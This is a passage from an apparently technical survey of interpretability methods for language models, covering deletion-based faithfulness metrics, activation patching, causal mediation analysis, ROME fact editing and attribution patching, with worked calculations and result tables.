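If $\varepsilon / (L\delta)$ is 0.1, ten trials give a probability of 89%. The number of runs needed rises quickly when several features vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 in their example with ten features. With a language model, a user can often ask a more specific question, such as whether the answer depends on "France", and test it by replacing that word with "Germany" and running the model again.

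## Checking highlighted tokens by removing them

Users usually see attention maps and gradient scores as highlighted words in a text. One way to test a highlight is to remove those words and run the model again. If the words mattered, the model should become less sure of its answer. The opposite test gives the model only the highlighted words, and the answer should stay much the same. Neither test depends on how the scores were computed, so researchers can use both to compare an attention map with Integrated Gradients.

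### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two tests into standard measures. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for the label it chose on the full text $x$, and $r$ is the set of highlighted words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

Suppose a model rates a review as negative with a probability of 0.90. Removing the highlighted words lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. Keeping only those words lowers it to 0.84, so sufficiency is 0.06. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Some later papers reverse the sign of one of these measures, so readers need to check whether higher or lower scores are better before comparing figures.

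Both measures depend on how many words count as highlighted, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also reported results for random scores, because removing any words tends to lower the probability. On film reviews, random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for simple gradients and 0.187 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's answers on many altered copies of a text.

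ERASER's seven datasets also include passages that people marked as the evidence for each label. Of the three methods, attention agreed most with these passages on the film reviews and LIME agreed least, but their ranking for faithfulness was the reverse.

### What deletion does to the text

Deleting words leaves out-of-distribution fragments, so a drop in probability may only show that the model handles broken text badly. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can distort the scores. They trained a detector to tell full reviews from the fragments used in the tests. Their program sent full reviews to the original model, but when the detector recognised a fragment, the program returned whatever probability would give the best score.

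Comprehensiveness for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights on full reviews stayed the same. Random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real highlighting method had scored before. Ordinary models don't contain such a detector, but the trick works because both measures depend on how a model handles texts that nobody would write.

Repetition causes the opposite error, because removing one of several clues to the same answer may change the output little. *GIM* (2025) describes a similar effect inside attention heads. When several positions carry similar information and one position's attention score is removed, softmax gives more weight to the others. The output hardly changes, so the test underestimates that position's importance.

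Replacing tokens instead of removing them keeps the input closer to real text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) replaces the tokens an attribution method ranks highest with plausible alternatives until the model ranks a chosen token above its original prediction. The attribution method that needs the fewest replacements counts as the most faithful, but the result also depends on how good the replacements are.

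### One highlight, two kinds of removal

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make the choice of removal method part of the test. They measure how much of the model's original score survives when it keeps only the highlighted words:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty input})}.$$

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With everything else deleted, the score is 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or about 0.79.

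The second method, retrieval infill, fills the gaps with words from other reviews, such as "slow" and "familiar". If the score is then 0.61, retention is 0.11 / 0.28, or 0.39. The inserted words also affect the score, and some may push it in the opposite direction from the two highlighted words. Basu and Chakraborty filter out words that reveal a label, but the filter is imperfect.

The values 0.79 and 0.39 need a baseline, so Basu and Chakraborty draw 50 random sets of the same number of tokens and treat them in the same way. The win rate is the share of random sets that the highlight beats. Under deletion, beating 46 of the 50 gives a win rate of 92%, which they describe as strong faithfulness. For a single text, the evidence is weaker than that description suggests, because their own formula for the p-value, the chance that a random highlight would do at least this well, gives (1 + 4)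 / 51, or about 0.10. An average win rate of 92% over hundreds of texts would be much more convincing.

### Results for seven models

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest was GPT-2, listed at 1.5 billion parameters, which makes it much larger than GPT-2 Small. The others came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and LFM2 families. The four English tasks were classifying the sentiment of short film reviews, classifying the sentiment of long film reviews, sorting news by topic, and judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). Each test used 500 texts and kept the top 20% of tokens.

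They compared highlights from attention, averaged over all layers and heads, with highlights from a method they call only "gradient". This method was not Integrated Gradients, which they left out for models of 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory.

The largest gap between removal methods was 44 percentage points, for attention with Llama 3.2 3B on e-SNLI, where its win rate was 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under infill. The gradient method's win rate barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Someone who used only deletion would have judged the two methods about equally good, although the gradient method did far better under infill. This case is an outlier. Across 21 combinations of model and short-text task, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points in favour of deletion. On long reviews the gap usually favoured infill, probably because deleting 80% of a long text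 leaves something very unlike a review.

When tokens were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call anti-faithful. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. The label is harsh for some of them, since nine had win rates between 45% and 50%, and ties count as losses. Other failures were clear. For example, in a short review with the words "fast, funny, enjoyable", the gradient method picked "a" for Llama 3.1 8B and did not beat any of the random sets.

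The win rate for gradients also depended on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2, it was 15%, 24% and 69% with three versions of the e-SNLI instruction. GPT-2 answered about a third of the questions correctly each time, roughly what guessing among three labels would achieve, so these highlights explain the answers of a model that could not do the task.

Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between a highlight's win rate in the removal test and its overlap with the words people had marked as evidence (all correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04). They checked this only on e-SNLI, with GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. Each test used 351 to 493 texts, which was probably enough to detect a moderate correlation.

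In a separate test on BERT, Integrated Gradients never beat random sets by a statistically significant margin on any text in five datasets. Basu and Chakraborty nevertheless describe its results on such models as strong. Their correction for multiple tests may explain part of the failure. With 100 random sets per text and a correction across 500 texts, no text can pass unless at least 50 do. If Integrated Gradients had worked on 40 texts, the test would have recorded no successes.

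### Keeping the same amount of text

Comparing methods is fair only if each keeps the same amount of text. A test that keeps the top 20% of words ensures this, but some tests use each word's score as the probability of keeping it. A word with a score of 0.8 then survives in 80% of trials, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this effect on long film reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores also got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089 on a scale where higher is better.

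Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6, and the words keep the same ranking. Any other method set to $\pi = 0.6$ also keeps 60% of the words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

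### Attention against gradients

With this control, Huang and Chan compared attention and gradient methods on five datasets, including two in which the model writes free text. The table gives each method's average scores on their largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, where higher is better in both tests. It also gives the time each method takes per film review on the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Method | Keeping test, 70B | Removal test, 70B | Seconds per review, 8B |
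|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 | 0.31 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 | 6.45 |
| Input times gradient | 0.595 | 0.372 | 0.63 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 | 0.32 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 | – |

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines attention with gradients. For each dataset, they chose how many layers it uses based on the same scores they report, which gives it an advantage. Attention did better than Integrated Gradients on both tests and took about a twentieth of the time. In the removal test, Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than random scores.

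In a more conventional test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Huang and Chan removed tokens in order of importance and counted how often the predicted label changed. Attention again did better than Integrated Gradients, and both beat random order. Attention performed better here than the classifier studies of 2019 would suggest, but the result doesn't show that attention maps are reliable in general, because Huang and Chan tested only one summary of the last layer. They also ran Integrated Gradients with only 16 steps and compressed the 70B model to 4-bit weights.

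Part of attention's advantage seems to come from changes in the model's attention weights when words are removed. When Huang and Chan froze the weights at their values for the full text, input times gradient had higher averages than attention on both smaller models.

The methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the model needs surrounding context or because the scores rank the most important words in the wrong order. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about a highlight of three or four words.

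Kancharla (2026) reached a different verdict in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* after comparing Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and SHAP on short film reviews, using DistilBERT, a model with about 66 million parameters. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging" and gave similar results on repeated runs. Rollout often highlighted punctuation and the classification token, a marker at the start of the text, while SHAP varied with its settings. Kancharla concluded that Integrated Gradients was the most reliable of the three, but judged faithfulness by eye, without removing any words, so the study shows only which highlights look sensible on a small classifier.

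### Sentences and models behind an API

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can remove a sentence from the prompt and compare the answers. Finding the sentences that influence the answer this way takes many queries, since an adapted version of LIME needs 1,000 for a typical prompt of 15 sentences. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a small stand-in model to do the search.

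The method first collects prompts and responses from the target model and turns each sentence into a vector. The stand-in model learns to give low scores, called energies, to prompts and responses that belong together and high scores to mismatched pairs. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones fit a chosen response sentence and the rest fit it badly. Training takes about 20,000 queries and later explanations take none, so the method uses fewer queries in total than LIME after 20 prompts. It must be retrained for each target model and kind of task.

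Rezaee and colleagues tested the selections on models that wrote short biographies from lists of facts. They gave each model only the selected facts, then only the others, and used a separate program to judge whether each new biography still supported the chosen sentence. If the selections are good, the biographies written from the selected facts should support it much more than those written from the others.

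| Source of the selection | Gap, Llama-3.1-8B | Gap, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained stand-in | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME through the API | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The target model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words between facts and sentence | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The stand-in came close to LIME with much less computation per prompt. Rezaee and colleagues report that the stand-in beats the models' explanations of their own answers, but it does so only for Llama. Simple word matching did far better than the stand-in on two other measures, which compared sentence meaning and the probability of the original wording.

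The comparison with random selection is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods could select different numbers of facts. A method that selected every fact would do very well, since the model would have all the facts in the first run and none in the second. Huang and Chan's objection to uncontrolled amounts of text applies here too. Both models in the table have open weights and only stood in for closed ones. For GPT-4o mini, which is closed, Rezaee and colleagues checked whether the selections agreed with those of other language models, but not whether removing the sentences changed the answer.

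Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning by removing sentences from it. In a preliminary experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from three unnamed frontier models' reasoning on maths problems and asked for the answer again. They combined the results into a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the answer depends on the steps. One model with 93% accuracy scored 0.86, while another with 95% accuracy scored 0.01. The second model may not have used the steps it wrote, or it may have worked out the missing ones again.

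### A protocol for one highlight

The numbers below are rules of thumb for a single prompt and answer.

1. Fix the output to explain and the number of highlighted tokens before looking at any results. Leave the instructions and formatting tokens in place throughout.
2. Score the full text and the text with all its content removed. If the two scores are nearly equal, stop, because there is no effect to divide up.
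3. Keep only the highlighted tokens and record the score. Then restore the text, remove only those tokens and record the score again.
4. Do the same with 199 random sets of the same size from the same text. If the text is too short to provide that many, use every possible set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the gaps filled by unrelated text instead of left empty.
6. Accept the highlight if no more than nine random sets match or beat it in each of the four comparisons, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 in each.
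7. If it passes when kept but fails when removed, look for other words that carry the same information and test them together with the highlight.
8. Reject it if most random sets do better under both kinds of removal. Treat any other result as undecided, and try a natural edit, such as replacing "France" with "Germany", before relying on the highlight.

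## Locating a computation by patching activations

Replacing "France" with "Germany" in a prompt shows whether the answer depends on that word. To find which parts of the model are involved in that effect, researchers instead change an activation in the middle of a run and see how the output changes. The reasoning comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes causation from correlation.

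### The do-operation and three kinds of effect

Suppose an activation is high whenever the prompt mentions France. It will usually be high when the model answers " Paris", even if no later component uses it. Recording more runs would not show whether the activation affects the answer, but setting it to another value would, because everything else in the run up to that point stays the same. Statisticians call this the do-operation and write it as $do(z = v)$, meaning that the variable $z$ is set to $v$ regardless of its usual causes.

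A cause can also work through an intermediate step, called a mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for those may also affect the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), with the prompt in the role of the drug and a neuron or attention head in the role of the aspirin. Models are easier to study than patients because a model can process the same sentence with and without an intervention, whereas a patient can't both receive the drug and go without it.

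Their example is the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Let $y(x, z)$ be the ratio when the prompt is $x$ and the mediator has the value $z$, and let $z_x$ be the value the mediator takes by itself on prompt $x$. The three effects are

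$$\text{total} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1.$$

The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The direct effect comes from changing the word to "man" while holding the mediator at its "nurse" value, so it measures the influence that bypasses the mediator. The indirect effect comes from keeping the word "nurse" but giving the mediator its "man" value, so it measures the influence that passes through the mediator.

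### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied attention using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probabilities of "was caring", which fits a stereotype of the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer, and then replaced "she" with "he". In GPT-2 Small, changing ten heads had as large an effect as changing all 144. The first six they selected were all in layers 4 and 5.

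Head 10 in layer 5 had one of the three largest indirect effects, so the intervention showed that it affected the output. Vig had already picked out this head in 2019 by looking at attention maps, which could not show this.

To study individual neurons, Vig and colleagues used 2,873 short sentences about professions. Changing about 4% of GPT-2 Small's neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. But the effects of changing each neuron separately added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all the neurons together. They conclude that neurons amplify one another.

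Some of this gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.5, each has an effect of 0.5 and the separate effects sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by about 58, an effect of about 57. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions would add up. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the logits of "he" and "she", and later studies often use logit differences.

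### The patching procedure

Activation patching measures an indirect effect by copying an activation from one run into another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note that the residual stream suits this kind of analysis because each component adds its output to a running sum. The basic procedure, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, looks like this for the France example:

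1. Choose two prompts with the same number of tokens that differ in one respect. Here the clean prompt is "The capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt is "The capital of Germany is".
2. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logits of " Paris" and " Berlin".
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run. Let all later components compute as usual.
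5. Record the two logits again, then repeat step 4 for other layers, positions and components.

To make the results comparable, researchers usually express them as a share of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. If $LD$ is the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Berlin", then

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

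Suppose $LD$ is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovered share is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so patching this one activation restores three quarters of the preference for " Paris" that the corruption removed. The shares for different activations can add up to more than 1, because several activations along the same route can carry the same information at different stages and each score 0.75.

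Some high scores follow automatically from the setup. The two prompts differ only at "France", so restoring the residual stream there before the first layer recreates the clean run and gives a score of 1. Restoring it at "is" after the last layer also gives 1, because the model computes the logits from that vector. The informative scores come from the layers in between, where the score falls at "France" and rises at "is" as attention heads move the information from one position to the other.

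A single patch gives little information, and in practice researchers sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out. Testing the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at all five positions after each layer takes 60 patched runs, and testing every head takes 144, so researchers often use faster approximations on large models. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites a study that used patching to find where LLaMA-2 represents whether a statement is true.

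### Choosing the prompts

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts that handle the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian locates the parts that represent its language. A component that promotes city names in general does the same thing for both landmarks, so the landmark test would miss it even if the model could not answer without it.

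Some studies corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. This avoids having to find a matching prompt, but such embeddings don't occur in the model's training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this method with replacing the key words. They patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to find where it recalls facts. Noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16, while replacement words produced no obvious peak. The largest effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement words.

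They looked for the reason in a different task, in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". GPT-2 Small has attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and on normal prompts these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" in much the same way. When noise was used instead, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the activations of the earlier heads that guide them recovered the full logit difference after a replacement (a share of 1.04), but only a share of 0.49 after noise.

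Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. They recommend replacing words instead of adding noise whenever a suitable pair exists. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, however, replacing words produced a sharper peak than adding noise.

### Restoring or breaking

The procedure above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. A researcher can also do the reverse and put a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the answer breaks. Restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the answer back, and breaking tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the results can differ, using two components, A and B, that feed into a third:

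| What the answer requires | Restoring only A | Breaking only A |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer changes |
| Either A or B | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

An experiment that only restores activations would miss A in the first case, and one that only breaks them would miss it in the second. Real models contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head resembles the first case, and two heads that do the same job resemble the second.

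Restoring an activation late in the model can also bring back the answer without showing how the model found it, because the saved value already contains the results of every earlier step, including the essential ones.

### Probability or logit difference

The choice of measurement can change the ranking of components. If " Paris" and " Berlin" were the only possible answers, logit differences of 3, −1 and 2 would correspond to probabilities for " Paris" of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88. The recovered share would be 0.90 when measured in probability, instead of 0.75 when measured in logit difference. Raising the logit difference from −1 to 0 would add 23 percentage points to the probability of " Paris", but raising it from 2 to 3 would add only 7, so a component's apparent importance would depend on how confident the model already was.

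Measuring probability can also miss components that lower the score of the right answer. Two heads do this in the task with John and Mary. After a replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the two heads using probability, but both using the logit difference.

The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can shrink the lead of " Berlin" over " Paris" and so look like a partial recovery of " Paris". Checking the two logits separately should reveal this.

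### Where GPT-2 recalls a fact

The most influential use of patching has been to locate a model's factual knowledge. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL with a method they called causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the subject, "The Space Needle", then restored one activation at a time to see which brought back the answer, "Seattle".

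The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model predicts the answer there.

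When the team kept the MLPs at the subject token in their corrupted state, restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers no longer helped. Keeping attention corrupted instead had no comparable effect. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the prompt.

Their method, however, used noise to corrupt the input, used probability to measure the effect, and restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that each choice affects the results. Restoring several layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the same layers' individual effects. Restoring single layers gave a fairly weak peak. The evidence that MLPs help to recall facts is therefore stronger than the evidence for a narrow range of layers.

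Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by editing the model. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP as a store in which a key vector $k_*$, representing the subject, retrieves a value vector. To insert a new fact, it calculates the value $v_*$ that would produce the desired answer and changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*},$$

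where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps to limit the damage to other facts. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. On a set of 10,000 questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored its facts.

### Why a successful edit does not confirm the location

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well editing a fact there works, although edits should work best where tracing effects are strongest if tracing shows where a model stores a fact. The paper compared tracing effects with the success of ROME edits for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained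 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for causal tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and different goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2%. It added the most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, the task that most resembles causal tracing.

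These results refute the idea that tracing a fact reveals the best layer to edit. They also make ROME's success much weaker evidence for the proposed location, since edits worked about as well in layers where tracing found little. The tracing results may still be correct, because finding which activations carry information about a fact during a run is a different task from finding where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others, but they do not test this. Their experiments covered only short factual statements in English and two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

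Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. Earlier work had identified 16 heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, that seemed to represent truthfulness. Adding a simple vector to their outputs made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five were just as effective.

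A trained edit can introduce behaviour that the component never produced before, so its success is weak evidence of what the component normally does. Patching has less of this problem because it inserts an activation that the model itself computed on a similar prompt, but it can still create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

### Compensation by later layers

When a researcher removes a component, later layers sometimes compensate for the loss. In the task with John and Mary, removing a head that copies the right name causes a backup head, which normally contributes little, to start copying it. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023 and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

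Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference. If a researcher removes it and later layers put back 1.4, the measured drop is only 0.6. Another head that adds 0.8 but has no backup would appear more important. If later layers made up the whole 2.0, the researcher would see no change and might conclude that the head did nothing, although it produced the answer in the normal run. The experiment tests whether the model can answer without the head, not whether the head contributed in the normal run.

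One remedy is to freeze later components at their values from the normal run, so they can't respond to the removal. The drop in this example would then be the full 2.0. Freezing helped Kamath and colleagues with the "Aunt Sally" prompt. However, the frozen components no longer match their inputs, which may take the model out of distribution. Removing the head and its suspected backups together avoids this mismatch, but the researcher has to find the backups first.

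Restoring the head in a corrupted run can help too, since the backup receives no clean information there. But this will not reveal the backup itself, because it contributed almost nothing in the clean run and restoring its saved activation therefore adds almost nothing.

### Changing one concept in a closed model's prompt

These experiments are impossible on a closed model, but anyone who can prompt it can still intervene on the text. The simplest test uses two prompts that differ in one concept, such as the same CV with a man's name and a woman's name. If the model recommends the man in 30 of 50 runs and the woman in 18 of 50, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Repeating the test with many CVs would show whether the effect extends beyond that one. This test measures the total effect of the name but does not identify the mediators inside the model.

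In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to recover intermediate steps from text alone. Their method builds a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which human-readable concepts lie between the prompt and the model's answer. They tested it on Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and the closed model Gemini 2 Flash.

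The method first records the model's answers to a set of texts, such as descriptions of patients who may have migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The model then proposes concepts that distinguish the answers, and labels each text with the diagnoses that each concept supports. For example, it might label a headache as evidence for both migraine and sinusitis. The method drops concepts that rarely help separate the diagnoses.

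The original texts contain too few combinations of concepts to show which ones matter, so the model writes more. For example, it might have to edit a description of a patient whose headache gets worse in the light, removing the sensitivity to light and nothing else. It then labels the new text. The method accepts the text only if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others did. Otherwise, the model gets up to five more attempts. Each accepted text becomes the starting point for the next change, which produces a chain of counterfactual texts. Finally, an algorithm uses patterns of dependence among the labels to draw the arrows.

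Because there is no correct graph to compare the results with, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues checked whether the concepts with arrows pointing to the answer could predict it. These concepts predicted Gemini's diagnoses with 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 61% for other combinations of concepts and 33% for guessing. Across the three models and three tasks, their advantage over other combinations was 2 to 8 percentage points. This is weak support for the arrows, because the other combinations include very small sets of concepts, which would probably do worse anyway.

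A more basic problem is that the same model names the concepts, labels the texts, writes the changes and checks whether they succeeded. Its labels may not match whatever it used to make the diagnosis. The method also assumes that the text affects the answer only through the listed concepts, so an unlisted shortcut cannot appear in the graph.

In one of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' own tasks, the models had to choose the better of two replies to a question, and swapping the order of the replies changed the choice in more than 30% of cases. Position was therefore a major cause of the answers, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders to balance out its effect. But Gemini's list of concepts for a question about food omits position and contains only directness, practicality, completeness, clarity and understanding. Anyone who relies on such a graph should test its main arrows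 with new pairs of prompts, preferably written by a person or a different model.

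## Tracing the route from prompt to answer

Patching a component shows whether it matters, but not which earlier components supplied its information or which later ones used it. To find that out, researchers have to test the connections between components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which form 11,298 pairs in which one can feed into the other, and each pair needs its own patched run for every prompt. Researchers searching a whole model therefore usually start with an approximation, then use exact patching on the most promising connections.

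### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects of all the patches from one set of gradients. Let $M$ be the measurement, such as the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Berlin". Let $a$ be a component's activation on the Germany prompt and $a + \delta$ its activation on the France prompt. Exact patching measures $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, which Taylor's theorem expands as

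$$\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

Here $\nabla M$ is the gradient at $a$, and the Hessian $H$ describes how that gradient changes as $a$ changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, $\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta$. Two forward runs give $\delta$ for every component and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of components. This is input times gradient again, applied to internal activations with the other prompt as the baseline.

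The estimate fails when the gradient changes a lot between the two activations. Suppose $M(a) = 1 - e^{-3a}$, which rises quickly and then levels off, and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 1. The true effect is 0.95. The gradient at 0 is 3, so attribution patching gives an estimate of 3. Using the gradient at 1, where the curve is nearly flat, gives an estimate of only 0.15.

### The 2026 diagnosis and correction

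*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to how later layers respond to the patch. Earlier fixes focused on curvature in the patched component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost unrelated to it, with a correlation of 0.04. A correction that used only local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

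They correct for this by adding the second term of the expansion. Calculating all of $H$ would take far too much computation, but differentiating $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ once more gives $H\delta$ directly. In the example above, the second derivative at 0 is −9, so the correction is −4.5 and the estimate changes from 3 to −1.5. This has the wrong sign because a single step is too coarse for such a large change. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.88, close to the true 0.95.

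The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with John and Mary, and "facts" is the task in which a random token replaces one token of a factual prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
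| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

The five-step correction did about as well as Integrated Gradients, which would have taken roughly 25 GPU-days per task on the 8-billion-parameter model. The single step overshot on Pythia, as it did in the worked example. The original estimates were worst on the factual prompts, where the correction also helped least and every method left errors of 40% or more.

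Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

In the worked example, the score is 9 / (2 × 3) = 1.5, well above the suggested warning level of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that level caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the warnings were correct. The warning was useful for one head in GPT-2, which had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task but was ranked 27th by attribution patching. Its score of 1.32 was above the warning level, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

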